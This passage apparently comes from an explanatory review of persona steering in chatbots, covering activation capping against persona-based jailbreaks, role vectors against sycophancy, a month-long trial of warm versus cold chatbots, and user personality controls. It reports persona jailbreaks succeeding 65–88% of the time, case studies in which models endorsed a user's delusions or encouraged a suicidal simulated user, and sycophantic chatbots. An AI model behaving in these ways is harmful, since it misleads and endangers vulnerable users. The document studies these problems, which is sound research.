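A model further from the Assistant persona is more likely to give harmful answers, but distance alone doesn't determine whether it will. The team put Qwen into each of the 275 roles and then asked it harmful questions. Its position on the axis correlated moderately with how often it answered them (0.39 to 0.52). Qwen was about equally far from the Assistant when playing an angel and a demon, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon.

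In longer case studies, Qwen told a user that they were "touching the edges of something real", although the user's family was worried about their beliefs, and Llama encouraged a simulated user who expressed suicidal thoughts. Some of a furniture shop's customers will mention a divorce or a death to its chatbot, though few will want to discuss machine consciousness.

### Activation capping

An operator could counter drift by constantly steering towards the Assistant, but that also changes replies that need no correction. Lu and colleagues proposed activation capping, which sets a limit on the projection and corrects only activations that go past it. Despite the name, the limit is a minimum. For a vector u of length one along the Assistant Axis and a threshold τ, the equation is

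h' = h − min(u · h − τ, 0) × u

The software applies it to every token:

1. Measure the projection u · h, the same quantity that a persona-vector monitor uses.
2. Subtract the threshold τ.
3. If the result is zero or more, leave the activation alone.
4. If the result is negative, add enough of u to bring the projection up to τ.

If u = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 4, the activation (1, 0.5) has a projection of 1, which is 3 below τ. Adding 3 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (2.8, 2.9), whose projection is exactly 4. The activation (5, 4) has a projection of 6.2, which is already above τ, so it doesn't change. Parameterised steering would instead move both activations to the same position.

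The next table applies both approaches to invented average projections from a conversation with a shop's chatbot. The constant vector adds 2, and the cap is again 4.

| Turn | Customer's message | Unsteered | Constant vector | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about delivery | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | Compares two sofas | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | Mentions a divorce | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | Has nobody left to talk to | 1 | 3 | 4 |
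| 5 | Asks how to fit the legs | 5 | 7 | 5 |

The constant vector changes all five turns but leaves the fourth below the threshold. Raising its strength to 3 would fix the fourth turn but push the first to 9. Capping changes only the third and fourth turns.

To choose the threshold, the team measured projections in 912,000 replies, a mixture of default behaviour and prompted characters, and tried four percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. That percentile is also close to the average for ordinary Assistant replies. If those replies are spread evenly around their average, about half of them fall below the threshold and get at least a small correction. Capping may therefore intervene more often than Anthropic suggests when it describes the method as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour alone.

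Capping had to cover more than one layer to be enough. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

### Harmful replies and benchmark scores

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts, each combining a harmful question with instructions that give the model a persona likely to answer it. Without capping, these attacks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% according to the paper, and by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Even a 60% reduction would leave a success rate of 26% to 35%, so an operator would still need other safeguards.

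The reduction came without a loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved the scores. The team chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the results are probably a little optimistic. They also compared the capped models only with unsteered ones, so it is unclear how much a constant steering vector would have reduced the models' abilities.

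The team replayed the case studies with the same user messages and capping switched on. Qwen's replies no longer endorsed the user's delusions, and Llama's recognised the signs of distress and suggested talking to other people. These are a few selected conversations, and the later user messages were responses to the uncapped model, so a real user might have reacted differently to the more cautious replies.

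### Roles that a cap may block

Capping corrects movement away from the Assistant even when users ask for it, as they often do. Requests for a specific authorial voice were among the messages that moved models furthest along the axis. A novelist who wants a bitter narrator could therefore trigger the same correction as someone seeking criminal advice. None of the four benchmarks tests role-play or fiction, so the unchanged scores provide no evidence about whether capping makes either worse.

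Capping did not remove role-play entirely. The capped Qwen still played the information broker, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. This is ideal for a dangerous role but could spoil a villain in a game. Dangerous roles and harmless fictional ones may be hard to separate inside the model. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found signs that some of the features that distinguish the Assistant from a role-played character also distinguish it from a storyteller.

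How much a cap would disrupt a shop's chatbot depends on the persona. A patient, practical furniture adviser resembles the consultants and tutors at the Assistant end, so a cap would probably leave it intact. A cap would cause trouble for a toy shop whose chatbot talks like a pirate, because "pirate" was among the roles least similar to Qwen's default. The toy shop could instead measure the normal range of its pirate persona and set limits around that, though Lu and colleagues tested only the default Assistant. As with the relationship-seeking vector, the software would also have to detect when a customer legitimately asks for a different style.

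The normal range also depends on language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis separately for 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise explains little of the Swahili result, since the axes from two independent Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886.

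English was the only language in which the default Assistant was above the English threshold. In the other 30 languages, a cap set at that threshold would alter the model's ordinary replies, and the correction would tend to be largest in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues measured positions on the axis but did not test how capping changes the replies, so how much it would harm them is unknown. A shop that serves customers in several languages should still calibrate a threshold for each language.

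### Role vectors used against sycophancy

To reduce sycophancy, Kelkar and colleagues used three role vectors that Lu and colleagues had published: a sceptic, a devil's advocate and a judge. These vectors were not designed to target sycophancy. For comparison, Kelkar's team computed a vector that was, using about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They tested all four vectors on 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model picks one of two answers.

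"Preference" in the table is the change in how strongly the model favoured the user's answer, on a logarithmic scale. "Answers" is the change in how often it chose that answer, in percentage points.

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B, preference | Gemma 2 27B, answers | Qwen 3 32B, preference | Qwen 3 32B, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Sceptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
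| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |

Averaged over the three roles, the effect on preference was 68% of the targeted vector's on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. The paper emphasises these figures, but the pattern is almost reversed when the effect is measured by the models' answers, at 103% on Gemma and 62% on Qwen. The judge vector shifted Qwen's preference a lot but did not often change which answer it chose. The Gemma result is also more convincing, because random vectors alone reduced sycophancy considerably on Qwen.

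Under the sceptic and judge vectors, Qwen still agreed with true claims. In a small test of eight true and eight false factual claims, it answered all 16 correctly.

A role's name does not reliably predict how steering with its vector will affect sycophancy. Steering towards a scientist or a contrarian reduced sycophancy on Gemma, but on Qwen, steering away from them reduced it. Vectors for agreeable roles, such as peacekeeper and collaborator, did not reliably increase sycophancy. An operator using role vectors would not have to build a sycophancy vector, but would still need sycophancy questions to choose the direction and strength of steering.

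The test used single questions, so it doesn't show whether a sceptic vector would still work when a user presses the same belief for an hour, as in Qwen's conversation about machine consciousness. Capping could also undo part of the vector's effect if the two were combined. Kelkar and colleagues' role vectors run from the default Assistant towards the role, so adding one may lower the projection on the Assistant Axis. They steered Qwen at layer 32, and a cap at layers 46 to 53 would act after that.

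## A month-long trial of warmer and colder chatbots

Lu and colleagues had language models play the users in their long conversations, so their results don't show how a chatbot's manner affects people. Kirk and colleagues studied this effect in 2,028 UK adults, who talked every weekday for four weeks to Llama-3.1-70B steered with Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking vector.

Participants liked the friendlier versions more but didn't find them more helpful, and much of the extra appeal faded within the month. Friendliness also increased several signs of attachment but didn't measurably improve health.

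### The design of the two studies

The team assigned each participant at random to one of five steering strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people at each. Half of the participants discussed personal matters such as health, careers and relationships, and the other half debated UK policy proposals with a chatbot that argued in favour of them. The team also gave half of the participants a chatbot with a memory, by adding summaries of their earlier conversations to the system prompt. This made 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 groups of about 100 people.

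Each conversation lasted 5 to 10 minutes. Participants then rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 for how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. Every Friday they also answered questions about attachment, and they filled in health questionnaires before and after the month. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end, and dropout rates were similar across the groups.

In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session of 30 to 40 minutes and answered further questions after a month without contact. Comparing the two studies helps to separate the effects of repeated conversations from those of a single session, but the team did not randomly assign people to the studies, so this comparison is weaker evidence than comparisons within either one.

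Most of the published results compare the two friendly settings (0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1) and leave out the unsteered chatbot. The team chose this comparison because users can easily change the unsteered model's style through conversation. These results don't directly show what an operator would gain by making an ordinary chatbot friendlier.

### Liking and helpfulness

The table shows the average difference over the month, with the range of values that fit the data (the 95% confidence interval).

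| Rating | Friendly minus cold | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 7.4 | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| Engaging | 5.4 | 3.4 to 7.5 |
| Helpful | 0.2 | −1.9 to 2.3 |

The range for helpfulness is narrow, which makes a difference of more than about two points unlikely in either direction.

After the first conversation, participants rated the friendly chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the friendly chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points over the month, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 points per session, or about 3.6 points. Habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated experience, therefore explains slightly less than half of the narrowing, and the rest came from participants finding the cold chatbots more engaging over time.

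If both trends continued, the gap would close after about 12 more sessions. But the team fitted straight lines to four weeks of data, so their analysis can't show whether the gap would close or level off at a few points.

Ratings of conversations on personal topics changed in a similar way. Participants at first found these conversations 2.7 points more engaging than policy debates, but the difference disappeared when ratings were averaged over the month. They also rated the chatbot 4.3 points less helpful on personal topics.

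### The peak at moderate strength

Ratings didn't rise steadily with steering strength. They peaked at 0.5 and were lower at 1. The signs of attachment and people's interest in future AI companionship also peaked at moderate strength. To describe this pattern, the team fitted a curve of the form

rating = a + bα + cα² + dα³

where α is the steering strength. A positive b means that ratings generally rise with friendliness, and a negative c bends the curve down at both ends. The last term allows the two ends to have different shapes. In an invented example with a = 60, b = 4, c = −4 and d = 0, the ratings would be:

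| Strength | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 52 | 57 | 60 | 61 | 60 |

The friendly settings average 60.5 and the cold ones 54.5, a gap of 6 points. But the best setting scores only 1 point higher than the unsteered chatbot, because most of the gap comes from people disliking the cold versions. The real curves may be less lopsided, but a furniture shop deciding whether to make its current chatbot friendlier would need to compare the friendly settings with the unsteered chatbot.

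The peak's location is approximate because the team tested only five strengths. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop at full strength to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel when a robot looks almost human. A chatbot that shows a lot of emotion or claims to have had life experiences might cause a similar reaction. Incoherent text is a less likely explanation, since the earlier ratings from 297 people showed little loss of coherence at full strength.

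The typical chatbot of 2025, equivalent to a strength of about 0.3, was already near the peak, so making it much friendlier could have reduced its appeal.

### Signs of attachment

The weekly questions covered four signs of attachment. The last row of the table comes from a question that participants answered at the start and end of the month.

| Measure | What participants rated | Friendly minus cold |
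|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | 10.3 |
| Separation distress | Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Reliance | Using its advice and wishing to consult it between sessions | 2.7 |
| Self-disclosure | Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Future companionship | Likelihood of seeking an AI companion | 5.8 |

The trial measured "separation distress" with one question about sadness, so the name overstates the measure. The score rose by 1.9 points a week across all groups, and it rose about 0.9 points a week faster with the average friendly setting than with the average cold one.

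Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both their chatbot and a paid daily activity that 93% of them said they enjoyed. Everyone received the same rate, so pay can't explain the gap between the friendly and cold groups, but it might explain part of the rise they shared. Over the month, participants became sadder about the conversations ending while feeling less understood in them.

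The trial also included a measure that didn't depend on self-reports. At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down and could either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and brought no extra pay, but 44% did it. Goodbyes were most common with moderately friendly chatbots, but overall the friendly and cold groups didn't differ significantly, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of the people who said goodbye to that version, 15.8% felt more negative about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. The test therefore only partly supports the self-reports.

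People were about 1.6 times as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session. The rate after a month was 44%, and the odds ratio of 2.02 implies a rate of about 28% after one session. Kirk and colleagues write that people were "twice as likely" to say goodbye after a month, but it was the odds that doubled.

### Wanting without liking

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to repeat it. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. For example, someone may keep checking their phone while enjoying it less and less.

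Kirk and colleagues looked for this separation in each participant. They measured liking by the daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting by the weekly question about sadness. They then classified participants by whether each measure rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

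The team interpreted the combination of rising wanting and falling liking as a sign that dependency was forming. It was more common with friendly chatbots than with cold ones, and they expressed the difference as a "number needed to harm":

1 / (share with friendly chatbots − share with cold chatbots) = 23

A result of 23 means a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.28, it implies that roughly 25% of people with a friendly chatbot and 21% of those with a cold one would show the pattern, or about six and five people in every 23. The figure does not mean that a friendly chatbot makes one person in 23 dependent.

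The difference was larger between friendly chatbots discussing personal matters and cold ones debating policy. The rates were roughly 27% and 18%, or one additional case for every 11 people.

The figure of 23 is uncertain. The team tested only for an increase and got a p-value of 0.025, which implies that the data are consistent with anything from one additional case per 12 people to almost none. The evidence for the combined comparison is stronger (p = 0.002).

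The classification also uses only the direction of each trend. Someone whose sadness rose from 20 to 22 while their liking slipped from 80 to 79 would count the same as someone who had become miserable without the chatbot. The statistical model pulls each person's trend towards the group average. Average sadness was rising, so people whose own answers barely changed could end up in the "wanting rose" column.

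The word "dependency" needs care. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The review concluded that the studies did not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Kirk and colleagues also distinguish their finding from severe dependency, in which people continue despite harm to their health or livelihood.

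The trial measured participants' sadness and stated intentions. It doesn't show whether they would have used the chatbot more if they could, because they followed a fixed schedule of one conversation each weekday. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) said that people sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less, which doesn't distinguish stated intentions from actual use.

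### Health and mood

Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. The team combined the answers into an emotional health score and a social health score, and measured changes in both using standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary.

After a month, users of friendly and cold chatbots differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (range −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow ranges make a large average benefit or harm over four weeks unlikely. They are weaker evidence about vulnerable people, because an average over the general population could hide their reactions.

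The topic of conversation had a small effect on emotional health, with people who discussed personal matters finishing 0.06 standard deviations below those who debated policy. Compared with the single-session study, the policy group had improved and the personal group had not changed. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the personal conversations were a missed opportunity more than a direct harm, but this interpretation depends on the non-random comparison between the studies. The paper also gives the policy group's gain as 0.09, with a range of 0.08 to 0.25. An estimate normally lies near the middle of its range, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint.

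Friendly chatbots improved people's mood for a short time. Before and after each personal conversation, participants marked their mood on a grid. Those with friendly chatbots felt 2.5 points more positive afterwards than those with cold ones, but this effect shrank over the month.

Everyone in the month-long trial talked to a chatbot, so comparing the friendly and cold versions would miss any effect the two shared. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked access to more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also reported more in-person contact. Like Kirk and colleagues, they found no change in general wellbeing.

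About 84% of these users used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said that without it they had asked friends, family or colleagues for help. So even a businesslike chatbot might replace some human contact, and making its tone colder would not prevent that.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games daily for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or social health, and the word games were more habit-forming. This suggests that some signs of attachment could come from any pleasant daily routine, although a routine alone would not explain why friendlier chatbots produced more of these signs.

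### Beliefs about the chatbot

One of the largest effects was on whether people saw the chatbot as a tool or a friend. On a scale between the two, participants placed the friendly versions 14.5 points closer to "friend", though the average answer stayed on the "tool" side. This difference appeared within the first week and then remained stable.

People who had talked to friendly chatbots also rated AI systems in general as seeming 11.0 points more conscious. Their belief that AI actually is conscious was 4.9 points higher, although most participants still doubted it. A single session had no significant effect on this belief.

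Participants clearly noticed whether their chatbot remembered them, but memory did not change how likeable, engaging or helpful they found it. Memory moved their rating of the chatbot only 3.0 points closer to "friend". Friendly chatbots gave the impression of having a memory even when they had none. Participants rated them 13.2 points higher than cold ones on whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

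### Separating the parts of friendliness

The trial shows how the whole vector affects people, but not how much of the effect comes from warmth, humour, self-disclosure, claims of lived experience or the sycophancy that accompanies them. For example, it doesn't show whether kinder wording alone would have made people sad to stop using the chatbot.

*CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) tested such behaviours separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both sides of 2,240 conversations. In most, the chatbot showed one of 13 companionship behaviours, such as validating the user's feelings, claiming to have emotions or claiming a personal bond. In others, it was neutral for comparison, dismissed the user's feelings or stressed that it was an AI.

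In two experiments, 628 Americans and 3,646 people in four countries read and rated the conversations. On average, the companionship behaviours made people like and trust the chatbots less, and particular behaviours accounted for the effect.

This result looks like the opposite of the month-long trial's, perhaps because the two studies made different comparisons. Kirk and colleagues compared friendly chatbots with deliberately cold ones, while Anthis and colleagues used a neutral baseline. Both results could hold if people dislike both coldness and overt displays of friendship. The readers were also judging someone else's conversation, and a remark that feels kind to the person receiving it may seem false to an observer.

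The most similar later trial, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), tested agreement separately from tone. The researchers, who include all three who wrote the *Nature* article on fine-tuning for warmth, used system prompts to make GPT-4o sycophantic, neutral or challenging. They gave all three versions the same instructions on tone. Over three weeks, 1,364 US adults either discussed personal dilemmas with one version in 12 sessions or had no chatbot.

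People felt better and more understood after talking to the sycophantic version than after talking to the neutral one. Agreement alone can therefore produce some of the effects that Kirk and colleagues observed with friendliness. As in the earlier trial, the version of the chatbot made no difference to emotional wellbeing.

Participants felt less understood as the month-long trial went on, but in the three-week trial they felt more understood over time by both the neutral and the sycophantic chatbot, with a faster rise for the sycophantic one. The conversation topics might explain the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, where an agreeable chatbot has more to offer than in a debate about UK policy.

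They also found that people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral chatbot, though they spent as much time with others. In the month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness and social connection instead, so their null result does not rule out a similar drop in satisfaction.

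The month-long trial as a whole has other limits. It used one model, and the team paid participants £12 an hour to talk to it on a schedule. People who seek out a chatbot because they are lonely might respond more strongly, while people who want help with a delivery problem may not care whether the chatbot seems like a friend.

### Choosing a default tone from a short test

The friendly chatbots' advantage in engagement fell from 11 points after one conversation to 4 points after 20. A company that asked people to rate only one conversation would still have chosen the friendly tone, but it would have overestimated the advantage almost threefold. The size of the advantage matters if the company has to weigh it against more sycophancy or greater attachment.

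The short test is more misleading for chatbots that people use often. A furniture shop's customers may talk to its chatbot twice a year, so the shop mostly needs to know their first impression. A language-learning app with daily users would do better to collect ratings over several weeks.

In short tests, people can also favor a chatbot that agrees with them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people exchange three messages with each version of their chatbot and choose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version, mainly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. They did not report getting more useful advice than people who chose the other versions. A shop should therefore ask customers separately whether the chatbot solved their problem, and check its answers for accuracy. It should also test its current chatbot alongside the very warm and very cold ones.

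Kirk and colleagues see the same problem in how developers train models. Much of this training uses people's preferences after brief interactions, when friendliness has its greatest advantage, so it may favour traits whose appeal later fades. This is a reasonable extrapolation, but the trial did not compare models trained on early ratings with models trained on late ones.

A company may upset people when it corrects a poor choice of chatbot personality. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users grieved when an AI companion's personality changed.

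## Letting users set a chatbot's personality

A company can let each user set a chatbot's personality instead of choosing one for everyone. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) built experimental chatbots in which a steering vector's strength depends on the user. ChatGPT offers a menu of personalities and a few tone settings, but OpenAI has published little about how these work.

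### From budget to luxury

The vectors in the experiment represent tastes, not personality traits. The five dimensions are cost (budget or luxury), ambiance (touristy or hipster), age (for children or adults), time (evening or morning) and cuisine (Asian or American). If a user asks where to have dinner, the chatbot might suggest a casual chain at the budget end and a Michelin-starred restaurant at the luxury end. The study is therefore better evidence about the controls than about how people would use them to set a chatbot's tone.

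For each end of a dimension, GPT-4o wrote 50 to 80 sample replies, and the team trained linear classifiers to tell the two ends apart. The classifiers' coefficients became the vector. To score the steered replies, the team compared them with Yelp reviews:

score = similarity to reviews of luxury places − similarity to reviews of budget places

The team tested five models with 1.6 to 9 billion parameters on 30 real questions about travel, food and gifts. The score rose almost linearly with strength within a usable range.

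The team then added a stated preference to each question, and this preference sometimes contradicted the steering. On the cost dimension, adding the preference significantly changed the replies of only one model, Gemma 2 9B. The team chose that model for the user study so that participants could still influence the chatbot by writing to it.

### Selecting, calibrating and learning

The first interface, SELECT, has a slider from −100 to 100 below the conversation. The user can move it at any time, and the new strength applies immediately.

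CALIBRATE finds a strength before the conversation starts by showing the user two replies at different strengths and asking which is better. Suppose the strengths are −50 and 50 and the user slightly prefers the reply at 50. The lower strength then moves to the midpoint, 0. If the user now slightly prefers the reply at 0, the higher strength moves from 50 to 25. After two or three rounds, the replies seem about equally good, and the software uses the average of the two strengths, here 12.5.

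LEARN adjusts the strength from what the user writes. One classifier estimates how dissatisfied a message is, and a second step decides which end of the dimension the user wants:

dissatisfaction = 0.75 × probability that the message is negative + 0.25 × probability that it is neutral

A complaint about expensive gifts might be negative with a probability of 0.8 and neutral with a probability of 0.2. Its dissatisfaction score is then 0.65, and the strength moves towards budget in proportion to that score. A completely neutral message still scores 0.25, and the second step always picks one end or the other, so an ordinary follow-up question could also move the setting. The interface shows the current strength, for example "40% budget".

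### Results from 14 people

Fourteen people from the United States and Canada used all three interfaces and an unsteered chatbot that they could influence only through prompts. They chose gifts, planned a holiday, looked for restaurants and picked recipes, with a different interface for each task. Beforehand, they rated their preferences from 1 to 10. The table shows how well the replies matched the steering strength and the participants' stated preferences, and how often the chatbot was steered in the direction the participant preferred.

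| Interface | Correlation of replies with strength | Correlation of replies with preference | Strength on the preferred side |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELECT | 0.54 | 0.46 | 86% |
| CALIBRATE | 0.04 | 0.59 | 86% |
| LEARN | 0.40 | 0.26 | 57% |
| Prompts only | | 0.11 | |

Replies correlated with users' preferences at 0.44 across the three steered interfaces, compared with 0.11 for the prompt-only chatbot. But some of CALIBRATE's success may have come from users correcting it in words rather than from steering. Its replies matched preferences best, yet they had almost no relationship to the steering strength it had set. One participant ended up at −75, close to the budget end, and had to keep asking for designer options.

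Fourteen people are also too few to establish that steering did better. The published p-values are too small for 14 independent observations, which suggests that the calculation counted each reply separately, even though replies in the same conversation share a user and a task. Counting each conversation once would give a 95% range of about 0.16 to 0.66 for the steered chatbots and −0.45 to 0.60 for the prompt-only one. Chance could easily produce a gap this large. Bo and colleagues call the study exploratory and the baseline relatively weak, since participants got no help writing prompts.

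### What participants said about control

Participants did not feel significantly more in control with any of the steered interfaces than with prompts alone. They were also no more satisfied or likely to want to use the chatbot again, but they expected the steered versions to remember their preferences better.

In Bo and colleagues' study, the version each person was most likely to use again was SELECT for six people, LEARN for five, CALIBRATE for three and the prompt-only chatbot for none. If people had chosen at random, three or four would have picked the prompt-only chatbot.

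The interviews help explain the split. People who preferred the slider liked being able to fix one preference and use the conversation for everything else. Those who preferred LEARN wanted to say what was on their mind and leave the adjustment to the software. Even so, several wanted to see and correct what it had inferred, and one participant felt judged when it guessed wrong.

They also disagreed about the displayed percentage. Two found that it helped them understand what the chatbot was doing, while another ignored it because there was already too much to read. The user's idea of "luxury" may also differ from what the vector represents, and the percentage doesn't show this. Two of the 14 didn't put the slider on the side they had said they preferred. CALIBRATE partly avoids this problem by having people compare replies instead of interpreting a scale.

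### Personality settings in ChatGPT

OpenAI's help page on personalities lists a default style and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. A personality changes how ChatGPT communicates but not its abilities or safety rules. It doesn't apply to everything ChatGPT writes, so a user who chose Friendly still gets ordinary code. Saved memories, custom instructions and requests during a conversation can weaken or override it.

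In December 2025, OpenAI added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists that users can set to more, less or default, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) reported. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, reducing warmth should not change a reply's length or completeness. Its two sample replies about preparing for a job interview are both 26 words long, but only the less warm one mentions researching the company and confirming the logistics.

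ChatGPT also has a counterpart to LEARN, but unlike LEARN, it asks users before changing their settings. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) says that ChatGPT can offer to update these settings when a user keeps asking for a certain style.

Neither help page explains how the personality settings work. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* describes the newer options as probably an extension of custom instructions, which would make them a kind of prompt. Users' requests can override a personality, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because Gemma 2 9B also responded to users' requests while a vector was steering it.

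OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an unwanted increase in goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT's metaphors to a personality named Nerdy. Nerdy's system prompt asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor, and training rewarded the same style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to be higher for replies that mentioned the creatures.

ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, making them about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, yet during training, mentions of goblins grew at nearly the same rate without that prompt. Some of the responses that mentioned goblins then became training data for later models. OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never offered it, mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor.

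So OpenAI made at least one personality with a prompt and training, and nothing it has published about these settings mentions steering. The episode also shows a possible advantage of steering. A vector that acts only while the model writes one user's replies doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't change the replies of people who chose a different personality. It could still affect those people later if the company trained a new model on the steered replies.

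### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days. Many users objected under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model as an option for paying users. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. A petition to bring it back had almost 21,000 signatures soon afterwards, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026).

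Some users described the change as the loss of a particular individual. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a user who had named the chatbot: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) cried all morning and asked to be able to choose the earlier model again.

Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to discuss users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. People seem to have had two separate complaints, one about losing the model and one about having no say.

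In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used GPT-4o mini to classify 61,846 posts made up to the end of March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement.

These posts show that some people care a great deal about a chatbot's personality, but they don't show how many. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement, it said 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users in late 2025, so that could be hundreds of thousands of people. The percentage also understates demand if the total includes people on free accounts, who couldn't choose the model.

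The change involved much more than personality, since GPT-5 was a different model with different strengths in creative writing and other work. Users' descriptions of it as colder also don't prove that it was. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT models, notes that nobody had published a test of this claim, which its title contradicts.

### What a slider adds to a preset

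OpenAI presented its new personalities and its warmth and enthusiasm controls as part of its response to users who missed GPT-4o. A preset such as Friendly is warm and chatty, but it also discusses trade-offs and sometimes asks clarifying questions. Someone who wants only the warmth can use the separate warmth control, which has three positions. A slider could offer many more, which would be useful because people in the month-long trial liked moderate friendliness best.

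In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, Simo, then head of applications at OpenAI, reports that many users prefer simple, guided control, while a smaller group wants finer settings. For example, a customer asking a furniture shop's chatbot about a late delivery is unlikely to adjust a personality slider first. The shop would need a sensible default, and could leave the slider in a menu.

A slider also suggests to users that equal steps produce equal changes and that moving one control doesn't affect the others. The company has to test both assumptions, and the second is doubtful because personality traits often interact when combined. Bo and colleagues partly addressed the first by matching the ends of their scale to the range in which Gemma still wrote well. Their user study avoided the second by steering one dimension at a time.

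A warmth slider might also make a chatbot more sycophantic, as the relationship-seeking vector did. Simo says that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, though she can see why that would be a bad idea. A company could limit the slider to a range in which it had tested the accuracy of the replies. Users would have less control, but those who only wanted a kinder tone would be less likely to get worse advice.

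Neither kind of control guarantees that a personality will last. OpenAI launched its revised presets with GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and had retired that model from ChatGPT by 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A company can reuse a prompt with the next model, but the result may sound different. With steering, it would usually have to compute a new vector and recalibrate the slider, or a user's old setting of 40 could have a different effect. People who missed GPT-4o might still have felt that a newer model with a warmth slider was a different chatbot, even if its tone was familiar.

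### Telling users about steering

Users who move a slider know that it adjusts the replies. If the operator sets the vector instead, users may have no way to find out, because the conversation contains no instruction about it. Operators often hide their system prompts too, but users could understand a prompt if it were published, whereas a published vector would be a list of thousands of numbers that few of them could interpret.

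An example from Bo and colleagues shows why this matters, although they present it as an advantage. A woman on a low income wants to treat herself and asks for a restaurant. A budget vector makes the chatbot suggest something near the top of her usual price range instead of a Michelin-starred restaurant. This is helpful if she chose the setting, but if the company inferred her income from earlier conversations, she would see a narrower choice of restaurants without knowing there was a setting to correct.

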